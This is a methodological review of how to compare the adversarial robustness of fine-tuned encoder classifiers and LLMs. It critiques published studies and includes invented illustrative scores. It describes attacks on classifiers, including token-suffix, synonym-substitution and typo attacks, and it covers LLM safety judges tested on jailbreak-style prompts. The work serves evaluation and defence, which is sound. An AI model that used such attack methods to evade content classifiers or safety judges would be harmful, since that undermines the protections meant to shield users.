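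Training length may also matter. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues repeatedly attacked image classifiers while fine-tuning them. On one dataset, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after some 400 training steps, then fell to about 10% by the end, while ordinary accuracy climbed to around 90%. Text classifiers may not follow the same pattern. But if a team trains its encoder for ten passes through the data and its LLM for one, the LLM's shorter training may explain part of the difference between them.

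Training an 8B LLM takes roughly 50 times as much computation as training a 150M encoder, so a team may try 20 hyperparameter settings for the encoder and one for the LLM. It may also spend all its effort on tuning the LLM because the encoder is only a baseline. The team should give both models either the same number of trials or the same amount of computing time, and report which it chose. It should also choose the settings on validation data, not on the adversarial test set.

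Alderete and colleagues' decoder scored about the same whether it used a classification head or generated the word "safe" or "unsafe". Training it with LoRA to add a one-sentence reason after the label raised its accuracy by 4.0 points and cut false alarms on harmless prompts that look harmful from 66% to 29%. The reason comes after the label and can't influence it, so the benefit must come from training. A fixed sentence of similar length did not help. Some of the gain may also reflect a poor learning rate in the version without reasons, which scored 1.7 points higher at half the rate. If a team trains its LLM on labels with reasons and its encoder on labels alone, the LLM gets extra information about the task.

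A decoder can also classify a text by estimating how probable the whole text is under each label and choosing the label that makes it most probable, which an encoder can't easily do. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that classifiers of this kind consistently did better than ordinary ones when the data changed. If a team uses this method only for its LLM, some of the LLM's lead may come from the method.

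The input limit is easy to overlook. Alderete and colleagues truncated prompts at 128 tokens for the decoders that generated a label and at 256 for models with a classification head. About 81% of the harmful, adversarially rewritten prompts in one of their test sets were longer than 128 tokens, but 19% were longer than 256. A model with the shorter limit could miss a harmful request because padding text had pushed it past the cut-off.

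### Paired encoders and decoders

The Ettin suite from *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available control for many of these differences. It contains an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same layers, tokenizer and pretraining data, and almost identical training settings. They differ in reading direction and pretraining task, with the encoder learning to fill in hidden words and the decoder learning to predict the next one. Comparing the two can't separate the effects of these two differences. Alderete and colleagues used the suite's 400M pair.

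After fine-tuning on MNLI (MultiNLI, the inference dataset), the models had these accuracies:

| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Encoder's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5% | 77.6% | 1.9 |
| 32 million | 83.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| 68 million | 87.0% | 83.9% | 3.1 |
| 150 million | 89.2% | 85.6% | 3.6 |
| 400 million | 91.3% | 88.2% | 3.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8% | 89.9% | 1.9 |

The encoder scored higher than the decoder at every size, and the 400M encoder beat the 1B decoder by 1.4 points. Weller and colleagues also tried converting decoders into encoders by pretraining them further to predict hidden words. At 400M parameters, this used 50 billion more tokens and slightly lowered the decoder's MNLI accuracy, to 87.6%.

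These results concern ordinary accuracy. An encoder that is better at MNLI could still be worse at handling typos or padding, so the table doesn't show which design is more robust. A team can use the suite to test this by fine-tuning the pairs on its own task and running them on its own altered inputs.

The comparison between the 400M encoder and the 1B decoder is also less controlled than the comparisons within a pair. Weller and colleagues lacked the computing time to train the 1B models fully, so they trained them on about 667 billion tokens and the smaller models on 2 trillion. A fully trained 1B decoder might have matched the encoder. They also reported each model's best result from 160 combinations of settings, which probably makes all the scores a little too high.

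The largest models in the suite have 1 billion parameters. Weller and colleagues predict that a 3B encoder would beat the models that lead a ranking of text-representation models, which have 7 billion parameters or more. Their experiments don't show how an encoder would compare with an 8B LLM on altered text.

### Splitting up a 13-point lead

Suppose the team fine-tunes two decoders from a matched suite and tests them on the same altered inputs as its original two models. These scores are invented:

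| Model | Adversarial accuracy | Change in points | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 150M | 61% | | |
| Matched decoder, 150M | 58% | −3 | Direction of reading and pretraining task |
| Matched decoder, 1B | 68% | +10 | Size |
| Separate LLM, 8B | 74% | +6 | Size, pretraining data, tokenizer and the developer's training methods |

The changes add up to a gain of 13 points, but only the first two isolate a cause. Moving to a decoder of the same size lost three points, and making that decoder larger gained ten. We can't attribute the last six points to size. Greater size might have added ten points while a less suitable tokenizer removed four, or better data might account for all six.

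Even the measured effects of the first two changes depend on the order in which the team made them. Suppose the team also tests the matched 1B encoder, which scores 66%. Size then adds only five points between the encoders, and the 1B decoder beats the 1B encoder by two points. The decoder design lowers the score at 150 million parameters and raises it at 1 billion, so no single figure describes its effect. Testing both designs at both sizes would reveal this difference, which the table above does not show.

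The team would also need to train each model several times, because a three-point difference between single runs could easily be due to chance. If the team used Ettin, it would have to account for the shorter pretraining of the 1B models, or compare the 150M and 400M models, which were pretrained on the same amount of text.

To learn more about the last six points, the team could test a smaller LLM from the same family as the 8B one. If a 1B version also scored 74%, something other than size would have to explain its difference from the matched 1B decoder. However, developers don't always train every size in a family on the same data, so this comparison is useful but less reliable than one within a matched suite.

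A company choosing only between the original encoder and the 8B LLM may not need this breakdown, since the LLM scored 13 points higher whatever the reason. It helps if the company is deciding what to try next, because these invented scores suggest that a 1B decoder would provide more than half the gain with an eighth of the parameters.

### Test items in the pretraining data

An LLM may do well on a public test set because its pretraining data included the items and their labels. An encoder from 2018 can't have been pretrained on a test set published in 2021, so the risk is often greater for the newer model. Altering an input doesn't remove the risk, because an LLM that has memorised "A tender, funny film with a superb cast" along with its label may still recognise the sentence after a synonym swap.

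Popular test sets stay in use for years. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform that tested more than 50 models, used Adversarial GLUE and a later extension of it to score LLMs. Adversarial GLUE had been public for about four years by then, so some of the models may have trained on it, and a high score can't rule that out.

The team can check in several ways:

1. **Compare dates.** If the test set appeared after the model's developers finished collecting data, the model can't have trained on that set. It may still have trained on the originals, which are often much older.

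2. **Search the pretraining data.** This is possible for Ettin, because Weller and colleagues published the data and the order in which the models saw it. The team should search for the originals as well as the altered versions, since a single changed letter defeats an exact match. Most LLM developers don't release their data.

3. **Ask the model to continue an item.** If it receives the first half of a long, unusual text and reproduces the second half word for word, it has probably seen the text before. Failure to do so proves little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

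4. **Write new items.** The team builds a new set by the same method from texts written after the LLM's data collection ended, and compares the two leads. Suppose the encoder scores 61% on the public set and 60% on the new one, while the LLM falls from 74% to 66%. The encoder's steady score suggests that the new items are about as hard, so the LLM may have had help on the old ones. With 500 items in each set, the 95% margin on the change in the lead is about 6.6 points. A fall from 13 points to 6 only just exceeds it.

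The fine-tuning data also needs checking for overlap with the test sets. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 prompts in their ordinary test set also appeared in the training set, 34 of them with a different label. They removed the duplicates before testing. About a third of the prompts in another of their test sets, collected from forums, also appeared in the training data. The fine-tuned models with classification heads ranked the forum prompts at least as well as a prompted 8B LLM did, but they did less well on three other outside sets. The overlap may have helped, but the forum prompts also had a different kind of label, so it is hard to be sure.

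### Which ordinary test set to use as the baseline

Effective robustness adjusts for a model's accuracy on an ordinary test set. It works less well for comparing models trained on different data, because a test set that is ordinary for one model may be unfamiliar to the other.

Suppose a team trains an encoder on film reviews and an LLM on restaurant reviews. The encoder scores 95% on ordinary film reviews and 88% on ordinary restaurant reviews, and the LLM's scores are the other way round. Both score 72% on a set of altered hotel reviews. On the trend from the earlier example, a model with 95% ordinary accuracy should score 72% on the altered set, and one with 88% should score 50%. With film reviews as the baseline, the LLM seems to have 22 points of effective robustness and the encoder none. Using restaurant reviews reverses the result, although the two models did equally well on the altered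 reviews.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found the same reversal in real image classifiers. Some were trained on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and all were tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ordinary accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was measured on held-out YFCC images.

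Their solution is to predict accuracy on the changed data from both ordinary test sets:

logit(predicted accuracy) = a × logit(accuracy on set 1) + b × logit(accuracy on set 2) + c

Here a, b and c are numbers fitted over many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two datasets. Models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only baseline and zero with both baselines. For YFCC models, the average fell from 2.59 points to 0.77.

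Something similar may affect text. Awadalla and colleagues' prompted LLMs did better on new datasets than the trend predicted, but the prediction was based on accuracy on a dataset that many of the other models had trained on and the prompted LLMs had not. This could explain part of their advantage. Alderete and colleagues' prompted 8B LLM also scored below every fine-tuned model on data from the source those models were trained on, then beat them all on two of three outside sets. Alderete and colleagues don't claim to know why, since the 8B model was about 20 times larger, came from a different family and may have seen the outside sets in pretraining.

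If a team fine-tunes both models on the same labelled examples, the ordinary test set matches the fine-tuning data equally well for both. The models' pretraining data can still differ, and the team usually can't build a test set that represents an LLM's, because only the developer knows what it contains. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires full knowledge of the training data. A team without that knowledge can at least report ordinary accuracy on data from two or three sources and check whether each model's effective robustness changes with the source.

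### The evidence each claim needs

The claims in this table range from a report of one result to predictions about models and attackers that nobody has tested yet. All of them require checked labels.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This LLM did better on this set" | Both models' answers to the same items, with a paired interval for the difference |
| "This LLM handles this kind of alteration better" | New items that neither model's errors helped to select, enough of them for each type of alteration, matched false-alarm rates and a check for contamination |
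| "Fine-tuning this LLM produces a more robust classifier than fine-tuning this encoder" | All of the above, plus several training runs of each model and equal tuning effort |
| "The lead is more than ordinary accuracy would predict" | A trend fitted to a few dozen comparable models, with ordinary test sets that represent each model's training data |
| "Decoders are more robust than encoders" | Matched pairs at several sizes, tested on several tasks, with the same fine-tuning method and output format |
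| "Size is the cause" | Several sizes with the same design, tokenizer, pretraining data and amount of training, and a lead that grows with size over repeated runs |
| "LLMs are more robust" | Several LLMs and several well-tuned recent encoders from different developers, tested on many tasks and types of alteration, with sets built against both kinds of model or against neither |
| "It will withstand an attacker who adapts" | New attacks on each model with the same limits on edits and queries, including attacks by people who know how the classifier works; even then, the result covers only the attacks they tried |

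## What published comparisons have found

In published comparisons, neither LLMs nor encoders were consistently harder to fool. Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. When researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on the same data, encoders did about as well as LLMs or better in two studies, while larger LLMs handled misspellings better in a third.

### Larger and smaller models of the same design

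Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether size alone makes a classifier harder to fool. They used Pythia, a family of open LLMs with the same design and pretraining data, in sizes from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a classification head and fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples per task. They then ran attacks that added a short string of tokens to each text, separately against every model, and reported the median success rate over at least three training runs.

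On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a simple task that asks whether one word is longer than another, size made no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones seemed to resist attack better on film reviews but not on spam.

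Ordinary accuracy doesn't explain why larger models were more robust on one task and not another. It rose by eight or nine points from the smallest Pythia model to the largest on both film reviews and word length, but only the film-review classifiers became more robust. Attack success rates aren't comparable across tasks because Howe and colleagues adjusted the attack strength for each task to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%.

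The benefit of size also depends on what limits the attacker. Larger Pythia models took more rounds of searching to defeat, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of rounds. A larger Qwen2.5 classifier still takes more computation to attack, because each round does, but it offers little extra protection if the attacker is limited only by the number of attempts.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, found a similarly uneven effect with a different kind of attack. They fine-tuned three families of models on five classification tasks, then attacked each model by substituting words in its input. OPT and Llama are decoders, while T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. The table gives attack success rates on three of the tasks for the smallest and largest models they tested in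 each family.

| Task | T5, 60M | T5, 11B | OPT, 125M | OPT, 13B | Llama, 7B | Llama, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 73% | 77% | 16% | 19% | 15% | 16% |
| Long film reviews | 85% | 66% | 23% | 15% | 14% | 13% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 60% | 11% | 28% | 20% | 23% | 27% |

A larger T5 was much more robust on encyclopedia topics but slightly less robust on short reviews. Model family mattered more than size on the reviews, where the 125M OPT resisted the attack far better than the 11B T5. But the attack replaced about 20% of the words in those reviews against the large T5 and only 6% against the small OPT. The search may have had more freedom against T5, in which case the table makes T5 look more fragile relative to OPT than it is.

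Howe and colleagues tested only decoders, so their results are evidence about size but not about encoders. A 150M encoder might be more or less robust than a 150M decoder, so the Pythia results can't show how it would compare with an 8B LLM.

### Size and adversarial training

Howe and colleagues also retrained their classifiers on the attacks that defeated them. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new altered texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

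Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. For example, if a model with ten times the parameters needed a third as many rounds, it would still use more than three times as much computation in total, because each round takes about ten times as much. A team with few altered texts but plenty of computing time might prefer the larger model, while a team that can easily generate altered texts might do better with a small one.

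Large models that started out more robust kept their lead during this training but didn't extend it. Size helped more when the attack changed slightly. The researchers trained the models on strings placed at the end of a text, then tested them with the strings placed 90% of the way through. The large models kept most of their protection, while the small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the strings came at the beginning, although the researchers ran that test with only one random seed.

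In another test, Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on random strings and then attacked them with strings found by a search. The attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but the training did little for larger models, which were already harder to fool.

Retraining didn't give the defender a lasting advantage at any model size tested. If both sides doubled their computation, the attack success rate went up. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest, extrapolating beyond the models they tested, that a large enough model might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

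### Encoders and decoders on the same tasks

*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* compares models more directly. The researchers fine-tuned four encoders and six decoders to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias, using the same 600 training examples per task for every model. They then generated new adversarial examples for each model with TextFooler and another program that substitutes synonyms. The table shows the published results averaged over the three tasks.

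| Models | Fine-tuning | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa encoders, 110M to 355M | All weights | 75% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-2 decoders, 117M to 762M | All weights | 75% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-2 XL, Gemma and Phi-2 decoders, 1.5B to 2.7B | LoRA | 78% | 38% | 52% |

The encoders and the smaller decoders were almost equally robust. Differences between models of the same type could be larger. The attack success rate was about 41% against both RoBERTa-Large, an encoder, and GPT-2 Medium, a decoder of similar size, but 49% against BERT-Large, another encoder.

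The largest decoders were the most accurate on the original texts and the least accurate under attack. On political bias, Gemma 2B and RoBERTa-Large both classified about 70% of the originals correctly, but attacks succeeded 68% of the time against Gemma and 36% of the time against RoBERTa. Size may not be the reason, because only the largest decoders were trained with LoRA, and they differed from the smaller models in other ways too. Six hundred training examples may also be too few to show what a larger model can do.

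*MMBERT* (Xue, Dou and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned encoders and LLMs on Chinese hate speech, including posts disguised by swapping in similar-sounding characters or mixing in letters and emoji. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy on one set of ordinary posts and one set of disguised posts.

| Fine-tuned model | Type | Ordinary posts | Disguised posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | LLM | 81.3 | 78.2 |
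| Qwen2.5-7B | LLM | 86.8 | 82.1 |
| BERT | Encoder | 87.8 | 80.6 |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 88.8 | 81.1 |
| ChineseBERT | Encoder with pronunciation and character shapes | 90.8 | 86.3 |
| MMBERT | Encoder with synthetic speech and images of the text | 93.3 | 94.3 |

Among models that received only the text, Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse than BERT and RoBERTa on ordinary posts and slightly better on disguised ones. But the test set was a tenth of a collection of 4,582 disguised posts, so Qwen2.5-7B's one-point lead over RoBERTa on those posts amounts to about five posts.

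MMBERT, the researchers' system, scored highest. It converts each post into speech as well as images, which is useful when the disguise relies on characters that sound alike. It scored 91.2% on the disguised posts with speech but no images, and 87.7% with images but no speech. This is good evidence that pronunciation helps with this kind of disguise, but we can conclude little from it about encoders in general, since an LLM could also receive speech.

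MMBERT had another advantage because it learned during training to match disguised posts with their undisguised originals, while the other models received ordinary fine-tuning. All the models trained on posts from the disguised collection, so the test doesn't show how any of them would handle a new disguise.

Xue and colleagues chose the rival models' settings based on test set results, which can inflate scores. For some models, the published F1 score is higher than both precision and recall, which is impossible. The accuracy figures are safer to use, but the small differences between BERT, RoBERTa and the LLMs are not a good basis for choosing a model.

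### Misspellings and newer encoders

LLMs may have a clearer advantage on misspelled text. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) trains encoders and decoders on clean Bangla news to identify the events a text reports, then tests them on text with corrupted spelling. Larger decoders consistently lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but large encoders didn't reliably hold up better than base ones. Training on both clean and noisy text greatly reduced the encoders' losses. Comparing an LLM with an encoder trained only on clean text may therefore measure a weakness that adding noisy training text could largely fix.

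Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, offer a possible reason why models differ more in their response to misspellings than to other changes. They tested decoder LLMs and sentence-embedding models, and found that very different models lost performance at nearly the same rate when whole words were corrupted but diverged when characters were corrupted. They attribute the divergence to tokenization, which a typo disrupts more than a missing word does.

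Tao and colleagues also found that how a model was trained mattered more than its architecture. Eight encoders with different pretraining responded differently to noise at first, but much more similarly after the same brief additional training. If that holds for classifiers, weakness on typos isn't inherent to encoders. The noise was random, so the result may not apply to edits chosen to fool a particular model.

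*Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) reports that XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder fine-tuned to detect AI-written text, did very well on clean Korean essays but fell almost to chance once the typo rate passed 3%. A detector built on linguistic features did better from about 4% onwards. The researchers added typos only to the AI-written essays, so XLM-RoBERTa may have learned that typos suggest a human author. That would still be a serious weakness, because people want to evade such detectors, but a test with typos in both kinds of essay would show whether typos reduce its accuracy more generally.

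*Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained ModernBERT, a recent encoder, on original texts paired with altered versions. The trained model handled simple character edits almost perfectly, but it caught only about 51% of paraphrased AI-written texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones. The paper compares ModernBERT with a modified version of the same model, so it doesn't show whether a fine-tuned LLM would have caught more of the paraphrases.

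Text altered to fool an encoder can also mislead an LLM. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) describes a test of models that judge long answers to questions. The researchers used a fine-tuned ModernBERT as the surrogate and altered answers to change its predictions. Character edits succeeded on 25% of the test items and TextFooler on 15.6%. The character edits also lowered GPT-4o's performance by 9% to 10%, relative to its score on the original answers. The experiment doesn't show which model is more robust, because ModernBERT was right only about 65% of the time before the attack and the researchers didn't design an attack against GPT-4o.

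### Encoders and LLM safety judges

Companies that check chatbot replies for harmful content often use a second LLM as a judge, which is slow and expensive. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small encoder could replace the LLM judge. The researchers, from the professional services firm PwC, collected 563,216 pairs of prompts and replies, had seven LLM-based judges vote on whether each reply was harmful, and fine-tuned two Ettin encoders on the majority votes.

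They then tested the encoders and the judges on 42,899 replies from four recent LLMs to adversarial versions of prompts from the public benchmarks JailbreakBench and AILuminate. One judge in the table, Llama Guard 4, is a 12-billion-parameter LLM that Meta fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. The other three are general-purpose LLMs given instructions for judging safety.

| Classifier | F1 | "Harmful" items missed | Share of all replies flagged |
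|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge | 0.767 | 20.8% | 5.1% |
| SorryBench judge | 0.706 | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| Ettin encoder, 150M | 0.547 | 42.2% | 4.8% |
| Ettin encoder, 400M | 0.449 | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 65.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude judge | 0.319 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The 150M encoder had a higher F1 score than the 400M encoder, and both scored higher than Llama Guard 4. But the 400M encoder missed far fewer harmful items than the 150M encoder and raised more false alarms, which suggests that much of the F1 difference between them comes from their thresholds. The chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a safe one was 94% for the 150M encoder and 93% for the 400M encoder. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold, so the similar results support that explanation.

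The labels are a more serious problem. Jeon and colleagues took them from the two benchmarks, where they describe the prompts, and applied them to the replies without checking whether each reply was harmful. Suppose four LLMs receive a harmful prompt, and three refuse while one complies. A judge that flags only the harmful reply is correct about all four, but the test counts its verdicts on the three refusals as misses. A classifier that ignored the replies and labelled every prompt correctly would get a perfect score.

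The published figures also raise a question about how the labels work. The share of items labelled harmful equals the share a classifier flags, multiplied by its precision and divided by the share of harmful items it catches. For the 400M encoder:

share labelled harmful = 0.134 × 0.304 / 0.854 = 4.8%

If the labels apply to the prompts, only about 67 of the 1,400 original prompts were harmful. That seems too few for two benchmarks designed to test safety, so the labelling may have differed from the paper's description.

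The best judge, AILuminate's, probably had an advantage as well. The AILuminate benchmark supplied 1,200 of the 1,400 prompts, and the judge follows that benchmark's evaluation method, so the judge's high score may partly reflect a shared definition of harm.

Jeon and colleagues also tested the classifiers on a subset of replies on which the judges largely agreed. The encoders' F1 scores on this subset ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, depending on their size and training data. Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels limited the scores on the full set more than the encoder design did.

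But this subset was selected using the judges' own votes. Its harmful examples were ones the judges had flagged, so all seven judges had perfect precision, and the Claude judge's F1 rose from 0.319 on the full set to 0.999. The encoders were trained on the same judges' votes, so their high scores show that they can imitate the panel when it agrees, but not how well they recognise harm, especially in the disputed cases that the subset leaves out.

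Even with better labels, the study wouldn't isolate the difference between encoders and LLMs, because Llama Guard 4 learned its own categories of harm from different data, while the encoders learned from the panel's votes. Weller and colleagues published a matching decoder for each Ettin encoder, and fine-tuning those decoders on the same votes would have given a much fairer comparison.

The evidence on speed is stronger because it doesn't depend on the labels. On the same hardware, the 150M encoder processed up to 245 conversations a second, compared with 1.3 for Llama Guard 4. Jeon and colleagues suggest using the encoder to screen every reply and sending doubtful ones to a slower judge. A company that did this would need labels for actual replies to measure how many harmful ones the encoder misses.

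### Zero successes in seven attempts

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report a much larger difference between models. In their tests, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, while no attack succeeded against RoBERTa or Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They conclude that RoBERTa and Flan-T5 are far more robust than BERT.

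BERT's starting accuracy of 48% undermines that conclusion. The task was to label short film reviews as positive or negative, so guessing would give about 50%, and BERT hadn't shown that it could do the task. The fine-tuned BERT that Si and colleagues attacked had scored 92% on reviews from the same dataset. Gidatkar and colleagues used the base versions of their models and don't describe fine-tuning them, so BERT's classification layer may still have had random weights.

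The attack success rate doesn't correct for this. BERT classified 48 of 100 reviews correctly, and TextFooler reversed 45 of those answers, for a rate of 93.75%. But BERT was apparently guessing, so the result shows only that small edits could change its output, not that they disrupted a real ability to classify reviews.

RoBERTa's perfect result comes from seven attacks. The researchers gave it 20 items, skipped the 13 it got wrong and attacked the rest without success. If the attack's true success rate were 35%, it would still fail seven times in a row about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a fairly high rate. Another table in the paper gives RoBERTa's starting accuracy as 20% instead of 35%, which would mean only four attacks.

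RoBERTa could also have resisted the attack by giving every input the same answer. Such a model would have a low starting accuracy and an attack success rate of zero, as did RoBERTa and Flan-T5, which both started at 35%. The paper doesn't report how often each model gave each answer, which would show whether this happened.

The tests also differed between models. The paper describes BERT's task as sentiment classification and RoBERTa's as question answering. Its main result for BERT comes from attacks with TextFooler, while RoBERTa was attacked with another program, BERTAttack. Gidatkar and colleagues also count the 240 queries per attack on RoBERTa as work for the defender, although the attacker makes them. The study gives no reliable evidence about which model is more robust.

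### Whether fine-tuning weakens a model

Fine-tuning might make an LLM less robust by teaching it shortcuts. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* gives some evidence that extra training on a related task can also reduce robustness. It compared models fine-tuned only on 600 examples of a task with copies first trained on 12,000 examples of a related task. The extra training raised the attack success rate in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and task. For RoBERTa on political bias, the rate rose from 35% to 45%, although ordinary accuracy barely changed. But every model in the experiment had some fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning makes a model less robust than prompting does.

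*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) compared LLaMA-2 models before and after fine-tuning on mathematics or programming, using three classification tasks from AdvGLUE++, an extension of Adversarial GLUE. Fine-tuning often increased the drop in accuracy from original to altered inputs, and the 13B models generally had larger drops than the 7B ones.

This drop, called the robustness gap, tends to be larger for a model with higher ordinary accuracy, because it has more accuracy to lose. Asante and colleagues also report that fine-tuning improved ordinary accuracy, which may explain part of the larger drop. They fine-tuned on mathematics and programming, so their results don't show the effect of fine-tuning on the classification task itself.

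Asante and colleagues found a larger change when they asked models whether an action was morally wrong and added instructions meant to override the models' judgement. The 7B base model called immoral actions "not wrong" 10% of the time, which rose to 92% after fine-tuning on mathematics. The result is worrying, but without a matching figure for harmless actions, we can't tell whether the model answered "not wrong" to nearly everything.

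*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), by contrast, found that base models were the least robust to altered programming problems, models fine-tuned on ordinary data did better, and models fine-tuned on altered data did best. The study measured how often a model's first solution worked, so a model could score higher by getting better at programming, even if alterations still hurt its performance as much as before. This may explain some of the disagreement with Asante and colleagues, since fine-tuning can both raise accuracy on altered inputs and widen the robustness gap.

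In the Chinese hate-speech study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.0% on disguised posts when the researchers prompted it with two undisguised examples of each class, and 82.1% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also reduced the gap between its scores on ordinary and disguised posts from 10.4 points to 4.7. But the fine-tuned version had trained on disguised posts, so part of the improvement is the usual benefit of adversarial training.

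The effect of fine-tuning therefore seems to depend heavily on the training data. A team can check this on its own task by measuring accuracy on original and altered inputs for the prompted LLM, a copy fine-tuned on ordinary examples and a copy fine-tuned on altered ones.

### What each study held equal

| Study | Comparison | What was equal | What still differed or was doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
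| Howe and colleagues | Decoders of different sizes | Training examples, fine-tuning method and, within Pythia, design and pretraining data | No encoders; attack strength varied between tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | T5, OPT and Llama at several sizes | Tasks and type of attack | Pretraining, design and the share of words replaced |
| *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* | Encoders and decoders | Tasks, number of training examples and attack programs | Pretraining and tokenizers; only the largest decoders used LoRA |
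| Xue and colleagues | Encoders and LLMs on disguised hate speech | Datasets and the way they were split | Size, pretraining and MMBERT's extra inputs and training; settings chosen on the test set |
| *Beyond Clean Text* | Encoders and decoders on misspelled Bangla | Clean training text and corrupted test text | Size and pretraining |
| Jeon and colleagues | Ettin encoders and LLM judges | Replies and recorded labels in the test | Training data, thresholds and definitions of harm; labels describe prompts |
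| Gidatkar and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5 | Very little | Tasks, attacks and number of items; starting accuracy no better than guessing for BERT |
| Asante and colleagues | LLaMA-2 before and after fine-tuning | Original model and test items | Ordinary accuracy; fine-tuning was on unrelated tasks |
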